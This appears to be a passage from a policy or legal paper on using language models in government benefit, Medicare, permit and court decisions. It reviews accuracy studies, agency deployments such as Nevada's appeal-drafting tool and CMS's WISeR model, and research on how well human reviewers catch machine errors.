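The best evidence that models can fill legal gaps correctly comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a term from real agreements and asked people and language models what it had provided. The correct answer was the term the parties had written and signed. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did barely better than laypeople, experienced lawyers scored 59%, and the models scored 88%.

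When the researchers changed other parts of an agreement to favour a different outcome, the models' predictions changed to match, so the models were not just repeating common contract terms. The researchers also got good results with more than 100 other contracts.

The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual, which was still better than every group of people. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the particular contract. Accuracy in unusual cases matters to an agency because the law often provides individual judgement for unusual claimants.

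A statute may also have no hidden answer to recover. New Jersey's rule, for example, never included a sentence specifying how much shouting is compelling. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes that one correct answer exists, while critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the model can find it. The contract experiment addresses that criticism by using questions that do have one correct answer, but it leaves open what to do when the legislature never settled the point.

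### Accuracy and stability by type of work

| Work | Case | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a threshold | Loans and medical triage | 97–100% right after a decisive fact changed | Not tested |
| Judging documents | Two grade appeals | 44% and 55% right after a decisive fact changed | Not tested |
| Applying a rule or standard with a known answer | Which law governs a car accident | 100% right | Some errors among 61 judges |
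| Filling a gap with a known answer | Hidden contract terms | 88% right; about 60% if the term was unusual | Lawyers 59% right |
| Giving content to an evaluative term | "Basic life needs" | Close to the physicians | Physicians and psychologists differed |
| Marking where the rule is silent | Thai law exams | 22 of 26 in or near the majority's range | Examiners split 2–1 |
| Choosing a remedy | Financial complaints | 2.6–6.3% of paired decisions about money differed | Not tested |

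These experiments used different models and cases, so the rows cannot be compared on a single scale. Still, they give little support to the idea that accuracy falls steadily as decisions become more discretionary. Models did worst at judging documents, which does not count as discretion under the strict definition, and did well at applying a flexible standard where the answer was clear.

Older models often contradicted themselves on close legal questions, but in the Thai and Polish tests recent models mostly agreed with one another on open terms. A choice between two lawful outcomes cannot be scored for accuracy, because neither is wrong. Researchers can only test whether similar people get similar results and whether the decision changes with relevant facts but not with irrelevant ones.

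People were usually less consistent than models when researchers tested both, but none of these experiments compared a current model with unemployment examiners on real claims. An agency could make that comparison using closed files, asking the model and the examiners three separate questions: how many weeks the claimant worked, what the supervisor did, and whether that was a compelling reason to quit. The answers would show whether they disagreed about the facts or the law.

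### Short cases and full files

Nearly all of these tests supplied the facts in a tidy summary. A real benefit file may contain two inconsistent employer reports, a photograph of half a pay stub and a letter that doesn't contain the information requested. The decision-maker has to notice what is missing and ask for it. Robodebt and Tennessee's Medicaid system failed at this stage, and a model could score perfectly on short cases without being tested on it.

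Short test cases also separate emotion from evidence more cleanly than real cases do. Chun and Elkins wrote emotional stories that contained no relevant facts. A real claimant who writes about sleeping in a car is asking for sympathy but also reporting a fact that matters to a hardship waiver. A model that has learned to disregard emotional passages could miss that fact.

The summary a model is given can affect its answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had OpenAI's o1 condense each appeal to about 665 words and present both sides equally well. The three main models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the court on only 46% to 54%. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the summaries favoured one side, whereas the judges had the full arguments and record. An agency that used one model to summarise claims and another to decide them would run the same risk, and the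 second model could not correct for facts the first had left out.

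## Language models at work in public agencies

Agencies already use AI on full case files, including for work that requires interpreting the law. According to Caputo, the US federal government's 2025 inventory, as updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445, or about 12%, are high-impact. Under memorandum M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision, so these totals do not show how many systems decide cases and how many assist officials. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, puts the British public sector's AI contracts at more than 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion. The number of contracts is an even weaker guide to how many systems decide cases, because a contract for an office chatbot counts the same as one for software that assesses benefit claims.

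### Draft decisions on unemployment appeals in Nevada

In 2024 Nevada's employment agency had more than 10,000 undecided unemployment appeals, about 1,500 of them left over from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. That August the state approved a contract with Google for a tool that drafts the decisions.

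A referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, first holds a hearing. The tool then reads the transcript and documents, looks up the relevant law and recommends a decision. The referee checks this recommendation before issuing the final decision. Because appeals can concern why someone left a job, the tool may have to interpret a term such as "good cause" as well as count weeks and wages.

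Officials have given conflicting accounts of the tool's progress. In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, said that the tool wrote a decision in two minutes and the referee checked it in another three to five, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). He also said the backlog was "pretty much caught up now". The agency's entry for a technology award, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported that decision time had fallen by "up to 75%". It also described consistency as "significantly improved" but gave no error rate, sample size or earlier figure for comparison.

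Yet in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to launch it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The launch was late because the tool had been less accurate than the agency wanted, sometimes citing the wrong Nevada law or missing documents in a file. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems. Stanfield may have been describing a trial, and it is unclear whether the tool has since gone into regular use.

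The expected time saving had also shrunk. In March 2026 the agency estimated that a decision would take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, including five minutes for the tool itself and 10 to 30 minutes for human review. Without the tool, a decision takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The tool could therefore make a simple appeal take longer, but it would save at least two hours and 25 minutes on an appeal that used to take three hours.

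Google's contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct in nine cases out of ten. At that rate, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. Even a 90% score might not show that the tool can judge appeals well. If referees normally upheld 85% of the agency's original decisions, a program that always recommended upholding them would score 85%, whatever the files contained. The agency should therefore report accuracy separately for appeals that ought to succeed and appeals that ought to fail.

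StateScoop's *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims* reports a far stronger claim by Timothy Galluzi, the state's chief information officer, that the prescreening tool is 99.99% accurate and increased speed 30-fold. Galluzi may have meant the same project, but he didn't explain how either figure was measured. To be 95% confident that a tool makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the state would have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no mistakes.

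The award entry lists assessing witnesses' credibility among the tasks that referees keep, but the model's draft may already contain that assessment. If a worker testifies that a supervisor shouted every day and the supervisor denies it, the model can hardly recommend a result without assuming that one of them is right, and it has only a transcript to judge from. It would be safer for the referee to record findings of fact first and then let the model apply the law to them. Finnish law allows a similar division of work, but only with rule-based software.

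According to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a mistake that the referee misses may be hard to correct later because a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. The agency does not need a claimant's consent to use the tool, which the state senator Dina Neal has criticised.

### Medicare approvals under WISeR

Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers treatment that is "reasonable and necessary". Applying those terms takes judgement, though published policies spell out what they require for many treatments. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, an experiment in which six technology companies each apply those policies in one state. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including knee surgery for arthritis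 and skin substitutes for wounds.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure. Before treating a patient, a doctor sends records to the company to show that the patient meets the criteria. The company checks the records with its software and clinical staff, and should normally answer within three days. A doctor may treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the case before Medicare pays.

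WISeR's software may approve a request without human review but may not refuse one on its own. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the agency wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible and that a clinician must review every refusal. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, the chief executive of one of the companies said that requests that meet the criteria get an "immediate yes". WISeR therefore limits automation by the result of a decision, not by how much judgement the decision takes.

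A company can also dismiss a request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment, for example because the patient's Medicare number is missing. CMS treats dismissals separately from the refusals that a clinician must review. Dismissing a request over a missing number is close to a ministerial act, but it may leave a patient in pain waiting as long as a refusal would.

#### Who decides, and who gains from a refusal

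The clinicians who review refusals work with the companies, not for the government. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. The court in *United States Telecom* was worried about this kind of delegation to outsiders. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, the companies can earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request, unless the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal.

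To counter that incentive, CMS audits decisions, makes companies bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and can remove a company that is often wrong. But a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing the agency.

Appeals are a weak check on the companies. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it with more evidence or ask to speak to one of the company's clinicians. To use Medicare's formal appeals, however, the doctor must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and have it denied. Patients who give up before then are not counted in the appeal figures, so a low reversal rate would not show that the refusals were right.

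#### Refusals, delays and complaints

In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives were still asking CMS how many requests the companies had approved, refused and dismissed, and how often people appealed (letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Many of the figures now public come from EFF's lawsuit. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved.

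Together, the two companies issued more than 300 refusals every working day. EFF's account of the records does not give the number of clinicians, the time they spent on each file or how often they overruled the software, all of which are needed to judge whether their review was more than a formality.

Many of the documented failures did not involve interpreting coverage rules. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports that in February CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told the Arizona company that it had apparently sent no decision letters. Both companies replied that they had since fixed most of the problems. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready. A high approval rate at the start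 could therefore mean that nobody was reviewing the requests.

Other complaints concern how the companies read medical records. In HMP Global Learning Network's *The Human Cost of Automated Denials*, wound-care clinicians describe repeated refusals for lack of evidence that was in the patient's chart, such as proof that earlier treatments had failed. Their experience doesn't establish how common such mistakes are. But judging whether documents are adequate is also the task at which language models did worst in Chun and Elkins's experiment.

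It is unclear whether the companies use language models. According to EFF, little is known about how their algorithms work or what data they were trained on. An unnamed engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* said the software performs much like the text-analysis programs that insurers have used for decades. The engineer also said CMS employees make the final decisions, but CMS's guide contradicts this.

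WISeR could later require more interpretation. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, discussed adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and medicines that have no published coverage criteria. Without published criteria, a company would have much more freedom to decide what "necessary" means, and a doctor would have little to cite against a refusal.

### Industrial permits in Germany and building plans in Los Angeles

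Germany is testing AI on permits for large projects. According to the digital ministry, BMDS (2026), the SPARK modules extract information from an application, check whether it is complete in form and substance, assess it legally and draft a decision. An official makes the final decision. Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia are trying the modules on procedures for the national hydrogen network and on permits under the federal pollution control act.

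These procedures can involve either bound or discretionary decisions. An authority must grant a pollution control permit if the applicant meets the legal conditions, whereas approving the route of a new pipeline normally involves weighing competing interests. § 35a VwVfG would prevent a machine from approving the route on its own, but it does not restrict drafts that an official reviews and signs, so authorities can use the same software to draft both kinds of decision.

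BMDS's account of SPARK gives no error rates, measured time savings or figures on how often officials change the drafts. But the ministry has released the modules as open-source software, so other authorities could test them on closed files. They should test the completeness check separately from the legal assessment. If the completeness check wrongly records that an application includes a noise study, the legal assessment may treat the noise as measured, and the official would have to notice the missing study in a draft that looked complete.

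Building permits that the law itself calls ministerial would provide a clearer test of the distinction between ministerial and discretionary acts. Los Angeles is among the places where AI now checks building plans. If a zoning rule requires five feet between a house and the edge of the plot, the software has to find both on the drawing, read the scale and measure the gap. The law leaves no choice about the result, but the software can still get it wrong by mistaking a fence for the boundary.

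Small error rates also add up, because one plan has to satisfy many rules. If a house plan needs 50 checks and the software gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 50 right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), assuming the errors are independent.

To measure the software's performance, a city could have its staff check the same plans without seeing the software's results, then settle any disagreements by measuring again. It should count missed violations separately from lawful designs that the software rejected, because a missed violation might leave a family in an unsafe house, while a mistaken rejection might delay the owner by a few weeks.

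### Where agencies use human sign-off

| System | Work that involves interpretation | Who can approve | Who can refuse | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada appeals | Applying unemployment law to testimony and documents | Referee | Referee | Contract target of 90%; no test results in the agency's award entry |
| WISeR | Deciding whether records meet coverage criteria | Software alone | Company, after a clinician's review | CMS audits the companies; partial figures on refusals |
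| SPARK | Legal assessment of permit applications | Official | Official | No results in the ministry's account |

None of these agencies has confined AI to ministerial acts. In Nevada and Germany, AI helps with the legal analysis, and an official signs the result. Medicare lets software complete an approval even when the criteria need some interpretation, and requires a person only for a refusal.

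One practical reason is that agencies have used rule-based software for calculations for decades, so a language model has less to add there. The slow work that remains is reading transcripts, medical records and technical reports, and deciding what they prove. Stanfield, for example, said a referee could take up to a day to write up a hearing with several witnesses.

These three systems do not show what agencies usually do, because all three use AI for work that involves interpretation. Many of the 3,611 federal uses may involve no legal decision. But the three systems do show that a law limiting only full automation can leave an agency free to use AI for discretionary work. The people affected by these decisions are then protected mainly by how carefully someone reviews the draft.

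### Attributing gains and errors to the AI

Nevada had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in 2024, but the backlog had subsided by March 2026. If the AI tool was still in testing then, something else must have reduced most of the backlog, such as fewer new appeals or more staff time for each one. If the agency had launched the tool in 2024, it could easily have credited the tool with the same decline.

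Comparing appeals decided with and without the tool could mislead too. Referees might use it mostly for simple appeals and write the complicated decisions themselves. Decisions made with the tool would then be faster even if the tool saved no time.

WISeR's figures are even harder to interpret. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. So about 58% of the requests that failed at first (22 of every 38) were later approved. If the physicians reviewed the same records as the software, the software was much too strict. But if the requesting doctors had sent in missing test results before the physician's review, both decisions could have been right.

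The mix of requests has also changed since the launch. Doctors and clinics with an average approval rate of at least 80% learned on 1 June 2026 that they were exempt from review, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). For example, if half of all requests come from clinics with a 90% approval rate and half from clinics with a 40% rate, the overall approval rate is 65%. Exempting the first group lowers it to 40%, even though the company judges the remaining requests as before.

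Dismissals can distort the rate in the other direction. If a company approves 50 requests, refuses 30 and dismisses 20, it can report an approval rate of 50%, or 62.5% if it leaves out the dismissals.

CMS chose the WISeR states partly for "comparison feasibility", so it may be able to compare them with similar states outside the experiment, which would help to show how WISeR as a whole affects spending and patients' health. The comparison would not isolate the effect of AI, because WISeR also introduced a new approval requirement and a new way of paying reviewers. In April 2026, Hanson writes, 16 hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for treatments they used to complete in about two weeks. The new requirement probably caused much of that delay, and it might have done so even if people had reviewed every request without AI. To measure the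 effect of AI, CMS would need some companies to review the same treatments without it, under the same payment rules.

Nevada could run a simpler experiment by giving referees drafts for a randomly chosen half of appeals and having them write the other decisions unaided. Experienced referees who did not know which decisions had started as drafts would then check both groups for errors. If the error rate was 10% without drafts and 13% with them, the agency would need about 1,800 appeals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 100 appeals in each group would probably miss this difference, which would mean 300 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 appeals.

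## Studies of officials who review machine proposals and of public opinion

Nevada, Medicare and the German permit offices all rely on a person to catch the software's errors, and many laws let a machine help with discretionary decisions only if a person does this. Experiments suggest that people catch many errors when the software points to evidence and they have time to check it. They do much worse when they can judge the advice only by their own knowledge.

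### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence means accepting such advice when it fits one's prejudices. For example, an examiner who thinks young men quit jobs lightly might approve a draft denying a young man's claim but look for faults in one granting it.

Three Dutch experiments published in 2023 tested for these biases. In the first, 605 people read a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority,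 whether the source was an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. The researchers suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal. The design would also show no automation bias in people who trust algorithms and experts equally, even if they trust both too much.

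*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. They followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who behave this way will probably miss a machine's mistake if they would have made the same one, though they may catch a mistake that surprises them.

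Outright deference also seems uncommon in real work. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials and found that most combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgement, while some avoided the tool and few simply deferred to it. But interviews are weak evidence of this, because officials may not notice or admit that they rubber-stamp the advice.

According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), there is little evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and the scores' influence may fall over time. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found that the scores had no effect. Judges who ignore the scores avoid automation bias but also gain nothing when the scores are right.

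### Green's argument that sign-off gives false assurance

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 relied on officials' discretion to overrule the machine, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

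Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, typically to detain people the scores recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

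Green also argues that requiring oversight can do harm if the oversight does not work. An agency may adopt a tool that it would otherwise consider too unreliable, and front-line staff may take the blame when the tool fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully but had not chosen the system.

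Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing. The court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score, but a score that never changes a sentence serves no purpose.

The argument about blame is convincing whether or not reviewers are good at their job. The evidence on accuracy is harder to apply to language models that draft legal decisions, because much of it concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time of the decision, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An unemployment referee reviewing a draft can open the file and see whether the employer's letter supports it. Green also notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors.

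Overruling a score is not in itself a mistake if the law lets the judge either release or detain someone. But racial disparities in these decisions among people with the same score are strong evidence that something is wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing and show that its form of oversight works, instead of relying on individual reviewers. The agency would then have to let the public review the justification and get democratic approval before using the tool. Under this rule, Nevada would have to show how often its referees catch wrong drafts before it used the drafts in real appeals.

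### Right and wrong advice to caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. The caseworkers came from nonprofit groups that help people apply, so they advise applicants but do not decide claims. A control group of 31 answered without help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set how many suggestions were wrong.

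Caseworkers were right 57% of the time with the least accurate chatbots, whose suggestions were correct 53% to 73% of the time. They were right 76% of the time with the most accurate chatbots, whose suggestions were correct at least 96% of the time. Even poor advice helped on average, but the average doesn't show the harm done by individual wrong suggestions.

The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column shows how often suggestions must be right before they help more than they harm. If *N*, *R* and *W* are the caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion, a right suggestion and a wrong suggestion, respectively, this break-even point is (*N* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*).

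| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

A chatbot that is right 80% of the time would greatly improve answers to hard questions but slightly worsen answers to easy ones. The 81% figure is rough because it rests on only four easy questions. Still, a mediocre assistant may do the most harm in easy cases, which are closest to ministerial acts.

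The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. They also rejected good advice, averaging only 65% correct on hard questions with a chatbot that was always right.

The test differed from real work in ways that could affect these results. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and nobody lost food benefits because of a wrong answer. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, although busy caseworkers may also skim. In a 14-week trial of a similar chatbot on the job, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

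### Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested AI on a task much closer to the New Jersey example. Eight adjudicators at Colorado's unemployment agency worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit. The AI suggested topics to investigate and drafted questions for the worker or the employer, which the adjudicator could edit. It did not draft decisions. Each adjudicator used the tool in alternate weeks. The agency's quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which AI had helped to write.

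All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. But it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers found no overall difference in quality. In complicated cases, the adjudicators used the time they had saved to edit the draft. An agency that asked only whether its staff liked the tool would have overestimated its benefits.

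The reviewers also compared the new questionnaires with those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the ones that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial in 56% of comparisons, and the originals in 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because they were in a trial, and they had no backlog to clear. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the AI's effect, because the questionnaires improved even without it.

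The tool might help weaker adjudicators more. Two participants said it often suggested topics they would have missed. They wrote better questionnaires with it, which closed the gap between them and their colleagues. Two people are too few to confirm this, and the trial did not measure whether better questions led to more accurate decisions.

### Debt cases in which reviewers caught errors

If someone sued over a debt never responds, an American court can rule for the creditor by default judgment. In Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over debts respond, so the court's own review may be the only check on the creditor's claim. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

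Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a creditor suing too late, should have prevented judgment. The audited cases included a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, of which the court had rejected none, although six had major defects. Human sign-off can therefore be close to a formality even when there is no machine recommendation to defer to.

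The researchers then had 66 law students review cases, either unaided or with a tool built on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the tool recommended an answer and cited passages that the student could open in the original document. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

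The improvement came largely from fewer false alarms. Of 204 reviews, 32 involved a real defect in the date of the last payment or the time limit for suing. The published rates imply that unaided students found about 29 of these defects but objected to about 42 valid claims. With the tool, they found about 31 defects and objected to about 23 valid claims. This helps creditors with valid claims but does much less for people whom a court wrongly orders to pay. For another requirement, proof of who had owned the debt, students found only half of the six defects with or without the tool.

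Most of the work was close to ministerial. A student had to find a payment date and compare it with a four-year limit, or check that two amounts matched. A reviewer can use a citation to confirm a date quickly or to see what a supervisor shouted, but not to settle whether the shouting was "so compelling" that the worker had no choice but to leave. This kind of review therefore won't necessarily work as well for evaluative terms.

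### Time, explanations and deciding first

Time probably helped the law students, who had ten minutes per case, 80 minutes of training and a checklist. The Colorado adjudicators also worked without a backlog. But neither experiment varied the time limit, so they don't show how quickly performance falls under time pressure. With four minutes per case, the students might have got more help from the tool in finding evidence, or they might have stopped opening the citations.

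Explanations help only if they give the reviewer something to check. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The caseworkers in Los Angeles saw suggestions without citations, while the law students could open the source. This may be why the students caught more errors, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, and Worledge and colleagues did not test their tool without citations.

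Another possible safeguard, which Green considers promising, is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with 72 questions, participants answered first and then interacted with a language model. Their accuracy rose to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

They also moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong, by about half as much as when it was right. On average, someone who had given that answer a 50% chance would have raised the chance to about 69% if the answer was wrong and 82% if it was right. Deciding first did not stop people from accepting bad advice, but the experiment cannot show whether they accepted less of it, because everyone answered first. In an agency, having officials decide before they see a draft would also use up much of the time that the draft is supposed to save.

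Whether review helps depends on the reviewer's mistakes as well as the machine's. Suppose a referee catches 60% of wrong drafts but also introduces errors into 3% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 appeals that each have one right answer.

| Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts missed | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| 20 | 8 | about 29 | about 37 |

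Review removes a third of the errors made by the weaker model, but nearly doubles those made by the better one. An agency should therefore measure both rates, and measure them again when it changes the model. One way is to mix drafts with known answers into referees' normal work. This test works for counting weeks or checking a date, but not for a hardship waiver, which has no single right answer. For waivers, the agency has to check whether the official really considered the choice.

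### What the public accepts

Green cites research in which people saw algorithms' decisions as less fair and trustworthy than those made by humans and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Protesters have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". But people who use public benefits can also be frustrated with officials.

In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), ten American food-benefit applicants discussed how language models might help them. They complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently and that applicants could not check how the agency had calculated their benefits. They hoped language models could answer questions about their own situations and help caseworkers interpret policy consistently.

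These applicants wanted a machine to help with interpretation, which a strict limit on automation might reserve for people. However, they imagined caseworkers using the model as a training resource, so they would not necessarily let it decide a claim. Ten interviews can reveal complaints that a questionnaire would miss, but not how common those views are.

The applicants' views and a general distrust of algorithms don't show whether people would draw the line between ministerial and discretionary acts where the law does. People might object to a machine deciding a hardship waiver because the law gives the official a choice, because the family could lose a lot of money, or because the decision seems to need compassion. A survey that compared a parking fine with a hardship waiver could not separate these reasons.

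A better survey would randomly assign each person one of four cases: a count of weeks worked or a waiver, with either $40 or $12,480 at stake. Suppose the shares who would let a machine decide were as follows.

| Decision | $40 at stake | $12,480 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks worked | 70% | 45% |
| Waiver | 60% | 35% |

In this invented result, the legal choice lowers acceptance by 10 percentage points and the larger sum lowers it by 25. Public opinion would then be closer to Canada's impact levels than to Germany's ban on automating discretion. The survey should also vary whether the machine grants or refuses the request, since people may welcome an instant approval but want a person to consider a refusal.

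Even a well-designed survey measures what people say about an imaginary case. Someone who accepts automated refusals in a questionnaire may feel differently after losing a benefit, so agencies should also survey people who have received real decisions, including unfavorable ones. Public acceptance also does not make a decision legitimate. If 80% of people were happy for software to decide waivers, the other 20% would still be entitled to a lawful decision, and a statute that gave the choice to an official would still apply.
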